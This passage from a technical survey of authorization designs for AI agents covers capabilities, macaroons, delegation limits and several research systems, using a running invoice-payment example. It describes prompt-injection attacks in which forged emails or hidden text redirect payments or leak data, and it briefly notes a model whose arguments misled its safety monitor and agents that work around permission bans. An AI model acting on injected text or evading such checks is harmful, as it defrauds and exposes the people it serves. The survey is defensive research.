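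*Beyond Zero* describes a vision and reports no test results, so it offers no evidence on how often the engine would block honest work or miss a theft. The same uncertainty affects any system that relies on scores. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the actions it rates as 90% likely to be safe really are safe. A single company is unlikely to have enough known cases of harm to check this, and attackers change their methods. Shi and colleagues list as an open problem how to measure a model's confidence in a way that is calibrated and that an attacker cannot fake.

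Ordinary behaviour is also an imperfect guide to trustworthiness. NIST gives the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day, and whose account triggers an alert when it opens more than 100. That alert would catch someone who stole many records in a day, but not someone who copied 30 a day.

Attackers may also influence the judgement directly. Beyond Zero would use logs of an agent's prompts and plans to check whether its actions match what the user wanted. Silverlock objects in *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the internet company Cloudflare, that an attacker can shape this evidence with the same text that misleads the agent. The monitor that Anthropic tested on Mythos 5 had a related weakness, because the model's own arguments misled it. Sending a challenge to a person is a partial defence, because hidden text in a web page has no effect on someone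 who never sees it. It helps less with invoice 1042, where the clerk may have read and believed the same forged email.

The alternative is to give the agent fewer permissions, "so there is less to judge in the first place", as Silverlock puts it. If the accounts-payable agent can pay only the accounts on file and cannot edit them, a forged email cannot redirect a payment, however persuasive. Mistakes would also be easier to notice. If a limit is too tight, a supplier complains about a missing payment, whereas a score that is too generous may go unnoticed until the money is gone.

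Tight limits block useful work. Schneider notes that a rule stricter than necessary still prevents every violation, but may also rule out harmless behaviour, and at the extreme permits nothing. When supplier S really does change banks, the agent has to stop and wait for a person to update the account. People also tend to loosen limits that get in their way. Some of Google's services could not easily meet the BeyondCorp rules, so the company granted exceptions, each with a named owner and an expiry date. Osborn and colleagues found that as these exceptions accumulated, the answer to "why was my access denied?" became less obvious. Silverlock acknowledges that the people who set permissions may grant too much to avoid support requests.

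Fixed rules and a reasoning engine can work together, as Silverlock points out, and Beyond Zero already includes fixed rules. The fixed rules should be the outer layer, so that an attacker who misleads the engine gains only what the rules allow. For the accounts-payable agent, the engine could check the payments that the rules allow for duplicate invoices and unusual amounts. If it missed one, the money would still go to an account on file.

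## Capabilities: permission carried by the request

An agent that can pay only the accounts on file can still pay any of those suppliers any amount at any time. A capability can be much narrower. It names a particular resource and the actions permitted on it, and the agent presents it with the request. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues describe this as replacing the service's question "Who are you?" with "Can you prove to me that this request is authorized?"

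### A pointer with permission attached

According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for a hypothetical operating system that would run many users' programs at once. Each computation had a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specified what the computation could do with it, for example read it, write to it or run it as a program.

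A program referred to a segment by the segment's position in the list. It could ask for a word in the segment at entry 3, but if the list had no entry 9, "entry 9" referred to nothing. The supervisor, the core of the operating system, maintained the list and assigned the numbers, so a program could not gain access by making up an entry.

An access control list separates a file's name from the permission to use it. Anyone can type the name (SYSX)BILL, and the system then checks whether the requester may write to that file. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that this separation creates confused deputies, because one party can supply the name while another supplies the permission.

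### The compiler and the invoice again

In a capability system, Tymshare would give its compiler a capability to write to (SYSX)STAT, the statistics file. A customer who wanted debugging output would supply a capability to write to a file of their own. The customer who typed (SYSX)BILL had no capability for the billing records to supply. Typing the file's name would not help, because the compiler's own capability covers only the statistics file. Customers could still send output to any directory where they had a file, and the programmers would not need a list of sensitive names.

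This relies on the compiler using each capability for its intended purpose. Miller and colleagues consider a version of the story in which the compiler also has a legitimate reason to write to the billing file. If the compiler accepts a file name and then tries each of its capabilities until one works, the customer can trick it again. In the safer design, the compiler accepts no separate file name and writes debugging output only through the capability that came with the customer's request.

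The same approach works for invoice 1042 if the payment service issues one capability per approved invoice instead of a general payment token. The capability for invoice 1042 allows a single payment of up to 1,840 euros to supplier S's recorded account, and it contains the account number. The harness stores the capability and shows the model only a label such as "payment 1", much as Dennis and Van Horn gave programs only a number.

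| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| An email gives a new account number for supplier S | The agent has no capability for that account and can't pay it |
| The agent changes the account on file, then pays | The money still goes to the old account |
| A note on the invoice asks for invoice 1043 to be paid too | The agent can't pay it unless the clerk has approved it |
| The agent tries to split the bill into two payments of 920 euros | The second payment fails because the first used up the capability |

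Any error in the record carries over to the capability made from it. If a fraudster changed the account on file before the clerk approved the invoice, the capability will contain the fraudster's account number. The agent will also need a new capability if supplier S really has changed banks.

### Sharing permission with other agents

Agents often pass work to other agents and can fail to pass on the limits that apply to it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent forwards this request to a finance agent without the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment tool then receives a valid credential and pays.

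Bucci and colleagues use Marc Stiegler's list of seven aspects of sharing that people rely on in the physical world but that online systems support poorly. The table applies them to a company whose accounts-payable agent hands payments to a separate payment agent.

| Aspect | What it means for the payment |
|---|---|
| Dynamic | The clerk can share the permission without waiting for an administrator |
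| Attenuated | The clerk, who can pay anyone, shares only the permission to pay supplier S |
| Chained | The accounts-payable agent can pass this permission on to the payment agent |
| Composable | One request can combine finance's permission to pay with the warehouse's permission to read the delivery record |
| Revocable | The clerk can withdraw the permission |
| Accountable | Whoever shares the permission can name someone responsible for its use |
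| Cross-organisation | The payment agent can belong to a contractor with no account on the company's systems |

Attenuation means passing on a permission in a narrower form. In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) built a reference monitor that enforces this for teams of agents. Each capability records its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the allowed operations and destinations, and how many more times agents may pass it on. When an agent creates a capability for another agent, the monitor checks that no part of it exceeds the original. For example, an agent permitted to send a contract summary only to the user can't give a helper permission to send it to an outside website.

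Bucci and colleagues call sharing a password impersonation, as distinct from delegation. In their example, a nightclub admits each member by a secret code. If you tell a friend your code, the friend can get in, but you can't revoke that access without changing your own code, and the club can't tell which of you came. Under delegation, you can revoke the friend's permission separately, and the club can attribute the visit to the friend. An accounts-payable agent that pays with the clerk's token is impersonating the clerk.

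Delegation can also preserve responsibility along a chain. If Alice delegates to Bob, Bob to Carol and Carol to Dave, Alice doesn't need to know who Dave is. She holds Bob responsible for any use of the permission she gave him, Bob holds Carol responsible, and Carol holds Dave responsible. Software can record such a chain in signed credentials.

Bucci and colleagues think that forbidding people to pass on permissions makes systems less secure, because people get around the ban. Suppose Bob can query and update a database and wants to run a program that only needs to query it. If he can't delegate the query permission, he may give the program his password, which also lets it update the database and makes its requests look like his. He could also relay the program's requests himself, which is slower and still hides who made them. Agents seem particularly likely to find such workarounds, since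 they are good at completing tasks and don't fear punishment.

DelegateGuard limits how many times agents can pass a capability on. It also ties each capability to its holder, so another agent can't use a copy, but the holder can still relay requests for that agent. In the team's tests, raising the delegation limit above what the tasks needed didn't let any more attacks succeed, because every new capability was still at least as narrow as the one it came from.

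Revocation has to reach everyone further down the chain, because a worker may pick up a job that an agent queued after the user has cancelled the task. When someone revokes a capability in DelegateGuard, the monitor also refuses every capability derived from it. Tran-Truong and colleagues compared DelegateGuard with an allowlist, a fixed list of permitted destinations, in five tests where a worker tried to send data to a permitted destination after the user had cancelled. The allowlist let all five attempts through, and DelegateGuard blocked them all.

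A service that supports revocation must store a list of revoked capabilities. Expiry times keep the list manageable, because the service can remove an entry once the capability would have expired anyway. The capability for invoice 1042 could expire on Friday evening, at the end of the payment run. A shorter period would be safer if the capability leaked, but the agent would have to request a new one if the bank was slow.

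### How macaroons prevent holders from removing limits

A company could store all its capabilities in one central table, as DelegateGuard does. Another option is the macaroon, which lets its holder narrow a permission without contacting the service that issued it. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents the design as an improvement on web cookies. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature.

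The signature uses HMAC, a function that takes a key and a message and produces a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can work back from the code to the key, or produce the right code for a new message without the key. The payment service has a secret key K. For invoice 1042 it computes:

1. s₀ = HMAC(K, "payment 7731")
2. s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "payee = supplier S's recorded account number")
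3. s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount ≤ 1,840 euros")
4. s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time < Friday 17:00")

Each signature becomes the key for the next one. The service gives the agent the identifier, the three restrictions and s₃, but keeps K and the earlier signatures secret. When the agent presents the macaroon, the service recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with s₃. It then checks that the payment satisfies every restriction.

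Suppose the agent delegates the payment to another agent and adds the restriction "amount ≤ 1,000 euros". It computes s₄ = HMAC(s₃, "amount ≤ 1,000 euros") and passes on the list with the new restriction added and s₄ in place of s₃. It can do this without contacting the payment service because it already has s₃, the key for this step.

The agent can't remove a restriction. To remove the Friday deadline, it would need s₂, which it can't compute from s₃ because HMAC can't be reversed. It also can't compute s₂ from the beginning, because it doesn't have K. If it deletes the deadline from the list and leaves s₃ in place, the service will compute a different signature and reject the macaroon. The same happens if it changes 1,840 to 18,400. Adding "amount ≤ 5,000 euros" to the end wouldn't raise the limit, because the payment has to satisfy the earlier limit as well.

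This protection applies only to restrictions added before the agent received the macaroon. An agent that adds a restriction for a helper keeps its own, broader version. So the payment service or the clerk's software must add the limits meant for the agent itself.

The signature also can't limit the macaroon to one use, because a copy has the same signature as the original. So the service has to record that it has used payment 7731 and refuse any later request with that identifier, at least until the deadline passes.

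A restriction can also require proof from someone else, such as a fresh approval from a separate approval service. The software that adds this restriction creates a new key and includes two encrypted copies, one that the approval service can read and one that the payment service can read. If the approval service grants approval, it uses the key to sign a second macaroon, which may last only seconds. The agent presents both macaroons, and the payment service uses its own copy of the key to check the approval. The two services don't need any direct relationship. The approval service can also revoke the first macaroon by no longer issuing approvals for it.

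Macaroons are quick to check. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, compared with 458 for a conventional public-key signature. But verifying a macaroon requires the secret key, and anyone with that key can also forge one, so the payment service couldn't safely let a bank check the macaroon for itself. Birgisson and colleagues describe a public-key version that avoids this problem but takes more computation.

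Companies could use macaroons with the OAuth tokens they already have. Madden (2024) describes a version that expresses OAuth's usual fields, such as scope and expiry, as restrictions. But Madden also lists the lack of a standard for macaroons as a reason not to use them.

### Can anyone take a capability back or contain it?

Miller and colleagues reject as myths two long-standing criticisms of capabilities, that nobody can revoke them and that nobody can stop a holder from passing them on.

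Access granted through a capability can be revoked if the capability goes through an intermediary. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob access to a file but may later want to withdraw it. She creates a small program that forwards requests to the file, gives Bob a capability for that program, and keeps the ability to turn it off. When she turns it off, Bob and anyone he shared the capability with still have it, but it no longer gives them access to the file. David Redell described this method in 1974.

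The argument about containment goes back to a 1984 paper by Earl Boebert. It concerns two programs, one cleared to read secrets and one not. The uncleared program has a capability to write to an area of unclassified memory and stores a copy of that capability there. The cleared program is allowed to read unclassified memory, so it picks up the capability and can then write secrets where the uncleared program will see them.

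Miller and colleagues agree that this works if programs can store capabilities wherever they can store data. But most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data. In KeyKOS, for example, reading data and reading capabilities are different operations, and a program can pass a capability only to a program it already has a capability to reach. An administrator can therefore contain a group of programs by giving them no connection to anything outside the group.

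In a mailing-list exchange quoted by Frantz (2015), Jerry Leichter objected to this defence, complaining that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the capability model. Miller and Shapiro had argued in *Paradigm Regained* that the supposed proofs against capabilities looked only at how a system arranges access rights. That analysis leaves out what programs do with their access, and Alice's forwarder is just an ordinary program.

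The safety of these designs does not automatically carry over to AI agents. Miller and colleagues concede that both faults are real when capabilities work like keys that anyone can copy, as macaroons do. A macaroon is a string of characters, so a model that can see it can paste it into an email.

The harness can restore the separation by keeping the macaroons out of the model's text and showing the model only labels. If the model leaks a label such as "payment 1", an outsider can't use it. Bucci and colleagues mention a similar proposal by Alan Karp for an Agent Policy Enforcer, a conventional program that holds all the secrets and uses them on the agent's behalf. They consider it an open question whether agents can keep secrets.

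### Limits that travel with the data

Capabilities control each request, but an agent can still cause harm by combining requests that are each allowed. In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, looks up industry figures on the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list. The agent has permission for every step, but the salaries have left the company. They call this permission laundering.

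ChainCaps attaches the limits to the data. Every piece of data has a budget, which is the set of places it may still go. When a tool combines several inputs, the result may go only where all of them could go, and only where the tool's own rules allow. In symbols, a tool t that turns inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y gives it the budget

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

where Pass(t) is the most that the tool's output may ever be allowed and ∩ keeps only what the sets have in common. Suppose a rival asks the accounts-payable agent what supplier S charges:

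| Data | Show to the clerk | Email to supplier S | Email to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's question | Yes | No | Yes |
| Supplier S's price list | Yes | Yes | No |
| A reply based on both | Yes | No | No |

The agent can draft the reply and show it to the clerk, but can't send it. Because budgets only shrink, Jiang and colleagues can prove that if the system allows data to go somewhere, the data from every contributing source was allowed to go there from the start. The exception is a transfer that someone deliberately approves with a signed token, which works once and only for that transfer.

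A model may read twenty documents before it writes an email. ChainCaps can't detect which ones influenced the email, so it treats all of them as sources. As a result, once the agent has read the price list, it can't send the rival even a harmless reply. On a set of difficult but legitimate tasks, starting afresh for each task reduced the share that ChainCaps wrongly blocked from 45% to 20%.

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps as a proxy between agents and their MCP servers. They ran 56 attack tasks and 26 legitimate ones three times each with five models. Without ChainCaps, the attack success rate ranged from 25.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 67.8% (Claude Sonnet 4). With it, the rate fell to between 0% and 4.8%, and the agents still completed 96% to 100% of the legitimate tasks. The proxy added a median of 0.13 milliseconds per tool call. The models are no longer the newest, but this probably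 matters little for the defence, since the proxy doesn't rely on the model to follow the rules.

The attacks that still succeeded mostly used routes the proxy couldn't fully monitor, such as writing a script to run later or passing data between commands inside a shell.

The results also depended heavily on the manifests, the files that describe where each tool gets data and where it can send that data. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack and allowed every legitimate task when experts wrote the manifests. With naive manifests, it blocked 27.3% of attacks, and half the legitimate tasks failed. This dependence seems a more serious obstacle than the remaining attacks, because a company with hundreds of tools would need someone to describe each one correctly.

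### What a valid capability still allows

Macaroons, like ordinary access tokens, are bearer tokens. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) formally defines a bearer token as one that lets whoever possesses it exercise every permission it represents, whatever request led to its use. How much a leak matters depends on what the token allows. A thief who steals the capability for invoice 1042 can only pay supplier S what the company owes it, while a stolen capability to read the price list is more useful to the thief, even if it lasts only an hour.

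A service can tie a capability to its holder by issuing it to a particular cryptographic key, so that a copy is useless without the key. A macaroon's holder can also add restrictions just before using it, such as a lifetime of a few seconds and a single network address.

A capability that covers many resources can reintroduce the confused deputy problem. Suppose the payment service issues one capability for paying any supplier on file. The agent then has to name the supplier separately, and it may take that name from a stranger's email. The permission would come from the clerk but the name would come from the stranger, the same split that let a customer destroy Tymshare's billing records. Bucci and colleagues recommend that the holder first derive a capability for the one resource it needs and then use only that one. The agent's harness should do this before the model reads any outside text,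 since a misled model could derive a capability for the wrong supplier.

An agent can still use a narrow capability badly. It could pay invoice 1042 even though the goods never arrived. It could also leak information through a payment with the correct payee, amount and deadline. Bank transfers usually include a reference that the recipient can read, and hidden text in an invoice might lead the agent to put a rival's prices there.

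Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable for any monitor that ignores the content of messages. If the agent has permission to use a destination that outsiders can see, the monitor must allow a harmless message to go there. It must also allow a message containing a secret if the sender, purpose, data labels and destination are the same, because it cannot distinguish the two messages.

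Experiments with DelegateGuard show the same limit. In 45 attacked workflows with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, data leaked in 38 without DelegateGuard and in nine with it. All nine leaks were in a code-review task, where the agent's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read. In a related test, a monitor that looked for the secret in outgoing messages stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of five legitimate tasks because they involved sending the same confidential data to people allowed to see it.

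DelegateGuard also enforces whatever permissions it is given, including bad ones. When the team added one outside web address to the permitted destinations, as a careless administrator might for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. The other 15 failed only because they used revoked capabilities.

Many services don't offer narrow permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. Listing account summaries in Google Analytics takes a single operation, but the narrowest permission that allows it covers 73. Reading project metadata in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, requires a permission that covers at least 286 operations across ten services.

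A company can put a wrapper in front of such a service. The wrapper holds the broad token, accepts narrow capabilities from agents, and makes only the calls those capabilities allow. Semgrep suggests a similar arrangement for older services, with a label warning that the guarantees are weaker. The wrapper is a deputy with more authority than the agents it serves, so a bug in it could expose everything the broad token covers. But it is ordinary code, which engineers can inspect and test more thoroughly than a language model. The agent must have no other way to reach the service. A copy of the broad token in a settings file, for example, would let the agent bypass the wrapper.

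## Working out which permissions a task needs

A wrapper can enforce narrow permissions only after someone has decided which ones the task needs. Engineers can find a conventional program's calls in its code, but nobody can list an agent's calls in advance. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) notes that agents chain actions across systems without a person explicitly approving each step. When the clerk tells the accounts-payable agent to pay everything due this week, the agent might need only the invoice database and the payment service. But if one invoice mentions a short delivery, the agent might also need the warehouse's records.

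The permissions a task needs also depend on what the user asked for. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to teach an agent a job. One skill, deep-work, tracks periods of concentrated work and graphs them. Even if a user asks only to see the graph, the skill tells the agent to send the report to a Telegram recipient and to collect network settings and command history. Sending the report would be fine if the user had asked for it. Wu and colleagues count an action as over-privileged if the request doesn't authorize it, or if the task still succeeds without it. By this definition, 6,590 of the 68,312 published skills they analysed, nearly one in ten, showed over-privileged behaviour.

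The easy solution is to grant everything that any task might need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites two measurements of how common this is, neither of them about AI agents. Microsoft reported in its 2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report that the accounts it analysed used only 1% of their permissions. Koishybayev and colleagues (USENIX Security, 2022) found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are automated jobs for building and testing code, had more permissions than they needed. The 1% figure may overstate the problem, since some unused permissions are there for emergencies and Microsoft sells tools for managing permissions.

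### Five levels of restriction

A company can apply least privilege at five levels, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes.

| Level | Example for the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|
| Tools visible | The model sees the invoice and payment tools but not the payroll tool |
| Call | The agent may call `pay_invoice` only during the payment run |
| Arguments | The account number must match the one on file |
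| Data returned | An invoice lookup returns the amount and due date but not the supplier's discount |
| Authority passed to sub-agents | A helper that looks for duplicates may read invoices but not pay them |

The first two levels can't separate a correct payment from a fraudulent one, because both use the same tool. If the company hides the tool, it also stops the payment run. Restricting the tool's arguments protects invoice 1042 from a forged email. The last two levels matter even when every call is correct, since an agent can't leak a discount it never received, and a misled helper can't make a payment it has no permission to make.

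### Calculating the ceiling

The capability ceiling is the most an agent may do during one task, fixed before the task starts. It combines four limits:

ceiling = approved task template ∩ user's authority ∩ agent service's authority ∩ resource owner's policy

The template lists what this kind of task needs. The user's authority is what the clerk may do, and the agent service's authority is what the company lets this agent do for anyone. The resource owner's policy contains the conditions that whoever is responsible for the data or service has set. The ceiling contains only what all four allow, so if they set different limits on an amount, the lowest applies. The table shows the ceiling for the weekly payment run, using invented limits.

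| Action | Template | Clerk | Agent service | Owner's policy | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Due this week | All | All | None in a legal dispute | Due this week, not in a legal dispute |
| Pay a supplier | The invoice amount | Up to 5,000 euros | Up to 2,000 euros | Only to the account on file | The invoice amount, up to 2,000 euros, to the account on file |
| Read delivery records | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
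| Edit bank details | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read payroll | No | No | Yes | Finance managers only | No |

The agent can pay the 1,840 euros for invoice 1042, but only to supplier S's recorded account. It has to leave an invoice for 2,300 euros to the clerk. If a sales representative gives the agent the same task, the second limit allows no payments, so the ceiling allows none either. This keeps the agent from becoming a confused deputy. The ceiling also blocks some useful work. The clerk could check a short delivery, but the agent can't because the company never connected it to the warehouse.

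Most companies' access systems already have some version of the last three limits. They usually lack the template, and researchers have tried several ways to produce it.

### Templates that people write

A person can write the template for each kind of task. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests this arrangement with a reviewed file that lists the permitted actions and resources for each task. The model can't add to the file, and the service checks every request against it. The study compares a broad token without these restrictions with three stricter arrangements: a token that names the permitted actions and resources, one that is also tied to its holder's cryptographic key, and one that relies on a separate policy program. The key-bound version passed all eight of its tests, which included an action outside the permitted list, a stolen token and a replayed proof. These tests check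 whether the software enforces the list, but can't show whether the person who wrote it chose the right permissions.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) object in *MiniScope* that writing correct policies takes expertise and that fixed policies often don't fit the changing tasks people give agents. This objection is stronger for a general assistant than for accounts payable. A company that pays its suppliers every Friday can reuse one good template, so it is reasonable to spend a day writing it.

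### Policies generated from the request

A language model can write the template instead. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a model the user's request and the definitions of the available tools. The model then writes rules about tool names and arguments, such as one that permits Slack messages only to Alice. Ordinary code applies these rules to every tool call.

Sometimes the request doesn't contain enough information to write the rules. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. Progent's first policy permits only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent mail and post the summary to Slack, so the agent needs more tools. The model proposes a new policy, and a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines whether it would permit any call that the old one forbade. If it would,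 the change needs approval; otherwise Progent applies it automatically. Later the agent reads another email with hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if these instructions lead the model to propose permission to send email, the solver will flag the change. But the approver still has to distinguish the malicious request for more permission from the legitimate one, and both began with an email.

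The team tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks with attacks hidden in the data.

| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updates, with a person reviewing the policies | 0% |

The agents completed about as many benign tasks as before, and only 6% of policy updates needed approval. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Many of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Hand-written rules cut the rate to zero.

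These are strong results for attacks that need extra permission. But the team excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't designed to block attacks that stay within what the task needs. Those two are the closest to a fraudulent invoice, which also relies on an action the task allows.

Conseca, the system in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), also generates a policy for each request, using only the request, trusted context and the tools' documentation. Text in a stranger's email therefore can't influence the policy. If Conseca refuses an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent can try something else or ask the user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that the design assumes the model writing the policy is safe. It also objects that the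 planner, the model that chooses the actions, reads untrusted text, so an attacker could mislead it into working out what the policy allows and combining harmless-looking steps into a harmful plan.

CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), predicts which permissions a task needs before the agent has seen any files or tool results. Ordinary software validates the prediction and turns it into a limit on permissions for the whole task. When the agent hands part of the work to a sub-agent, it specifies the sub-agent's permissions, which must fall within that limit.

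### Permission for one exact payment

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the user's request to limit each argument an agent can pass. They point out that OAuth can let an agent make transfers, but can't restrict it to transferring $100 to Bob. A spending cap doesn't solve this, because a $500 cap would still let the agent pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100.

Their system, PAuth, sends the request to every service involved. Each service uses a language model to translate the request into the calls it should expect. Suppose a user wants to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. Chase would expect this call:

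transfer(from the user, to Citi, Citi balance ÷ 4)

If Citi reports a balance of 400 dollars, Chase accepts a payment of 100 dollars to Citi but asks the user if the agent tries to pay 101. Citi signs the balance together with a record of how it was produced, so the agent can't substitute another number.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 honest tasks and 634 harmful calls, which they made by changing arguments, swapping tools or skipping conditions in the request. PAuth accepted every honest task and blocked every harmful call. At least 44 of the tasks needed three or more tool calls, which a cautious user would otherwise have had to approve one by one.

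For the payment run, the payment service would check that each due invoice is paid in full to the account on file. It would flag an account number taken from an email, but it would still pay a bill for goods nobody ordered if the invoice database listed it as due, because PAuth treats each service's own data as correct. Each service also needs access to the clerk's request and a language model that translates requests correctly. Sharma and colleagues expect most translation errors to cause unnecessary questions to the user, since PAuth refuses anything it doesn't recognise.

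### The smallest set of existing permissions

MiniScope works with the permissions that services already offer. The agent first submits a plan, and MiniScope finds the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers every call in it. It gets the list of scopes for each call from the services' public documentation. For each scope v, let xᵥ be 1 if MiniScope selects the scope and 0 otherwise. It minimises

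Σ cost(v) × xᵥ

on the condition that the selected scopes cover every planned call. The cost of a scope is the number of different operations it permits. MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scopes that the agent doesn't yet have.

Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, and compared the solver with language models that chose the scopes themselves. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chose the smallest set of scopes 70–83% of the time, and two open models did so 20–34% of the time. They also used the solver to find six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector had permission for 50 operations but needed only 32, and it could modify and delete emails although its interface offered only reading.

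MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions that the agent's plan needs, but the plan may not be what the user wanted. In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to an invitation that contains an instruction to delete the email afterwards. If the agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope will correctly include permission to delete, and the user has to notice that they didn't request the deletion. If the agent already has permission to send email and a hidden instruction changes only the recipient, MiniScope won't prompt the user.

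The experiments measured permissions, speed and interruptions, so they don't show how many attacks MiniScope would stop. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Asking this often may not provide much protection. Parkinson and colleagues cite a March 2026 post in which Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, although many of those prompts were presumably for harmless actions.

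### When there is no single smallest set

Suppose the accounts-payable agent needs to look up supplier S's payment terms, and only two permissions in the company's finance system would allow this.

| Permission | Read supplier records | Edit supplier records | Read payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage suppliers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read all finance data | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose either of two permissions is enough for a task, and neither contains the other. A misled agent could use the first to change a supplier's bank details, or the second to leak salaries. Each permission allows two kinds of action, so the company can't tell which is smaller by counting them and has to decide which risk it would rather take.

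Xu also used Microsoft's and Google's permission tables to measure how often a task has no single smallest set of permissions. For tasks built from groups of related operations, the rate was 29.8–33.3% in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 and related services. The rate varies with the type of access, and the highest figure rests on only 24 tasks. The rate for Google was 3.2%, which Xu links to Google's more finely divided permissions. Nobody knows how often real agents meet the problem, because Xu generated the tasks from the tables instead of observing agents at work.

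One BigQuery permission for reading project metadata covers 286 operations, and by Xu's count 144 of them change something. A read-only alternative covers 565 operations, of which Xu counts only 61 that change anything. MiniScope's cost formula would favour the first permission because it covers fewer operations, but a company worried about damage might well prefer the second.

A risk rating doesn't necessarily help in choosing between competing permissions. Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4, but both permissions have the same rating in 67.4% and 74.4% of competing pairs for the two main types of access. In one such pair, both are rated 4, although one covers 355 endpoints and the other covers 11. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permission. The service could also remove the dilemma by adding a narrower permission. In the finance example, a permission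 only to read supplier records would be narrower than both existing options.

### Combining role, task and policy

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a calculation similar to the four-way ceiling. The system takes a task description and the user's department, and selects from 15 permissions. It grants a permission only if the department may have it, a classifier predicts that the task needs it, and company policy doesn't forbid it in combination with the others. Noyan's earlier *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* presented the design and a set of 600 tasks at a fictional company. Noyan trained the classifier, a small language model, on 500 of these tasks and used the other 100 as the test.

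Noyan gave each permission a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to its risk, for a total of 31. Departmental limits alone removed 27.9% of this total, and adding the classifier raised the figure to 84.4%. However, 23 of the 100 tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Those losses also raise the score, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general model, withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%. The small classifier's rates at a comparable setting were 21% and 23%. Before the experiments, Noyan had set a standard for practical use, which required a model to withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and have an average precision of at least 0.90. No setting of either model met both conditions.

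The policy rules made no difference while the classifier was working. When Noyan removed the classifier to simulate an attacker bypassing it, the rules reduced the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5–13.6% but also blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. One rule prevents an agent that can read uploaded files from making web requests, since it could leak a document that way. Every department's standard permissions include reading uploaded files, so the data analysts' agents lost web access even for tasks that involved no files. Noyan suggests applying such rules when an agent actually tries to use both permissions.

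### Borrowing extra permission

An agent that starts with too few permissions needs a way to ask for more. Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege", in which an agent holds a small set of permissions by default and borrows others for a limited time. Its owner sets an upper limit on the permissions it may ever hold. Each borrowed permission uses up part of a budget that refills gradually, and the agent sees how much of the budget a step would use before choosing it. It can save budget by returning a permission early.

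In their example, permission to read costs 1 unit per minute, permission to write costs 3 and permission to administer costs 9. The system multiplies the total by a factor that rises as the agent approaches a dangerous combination of untrusted content, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something:

factor = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the combination already present)

The factor is 1.5 with one of the three elements and 3 with two. The system refuses the third element, whatever the agent's budget. A coding agent that has read public comments, which are untrusted, would therefore pay 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units per minute to read a public project's code. Adding write permission would introduce a second element and raise the price to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units per minute. An agent trying to conserve its budget would read first and borrow write access only after finding the fault. Repeated requests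 also raise the price.

Parkinson and colleagues simulate an attack that uses hidden text to instruct the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent obtains access to eight private projects before its remaining budget is too small for another. The ban on the dangerous combination then stops it from publishing the code. The budget alone wouldn't have prevented the theft, because a leak can take seconds. The simulation only illustrates the idea, and the researchers leave open whether real agents would respond to prices.

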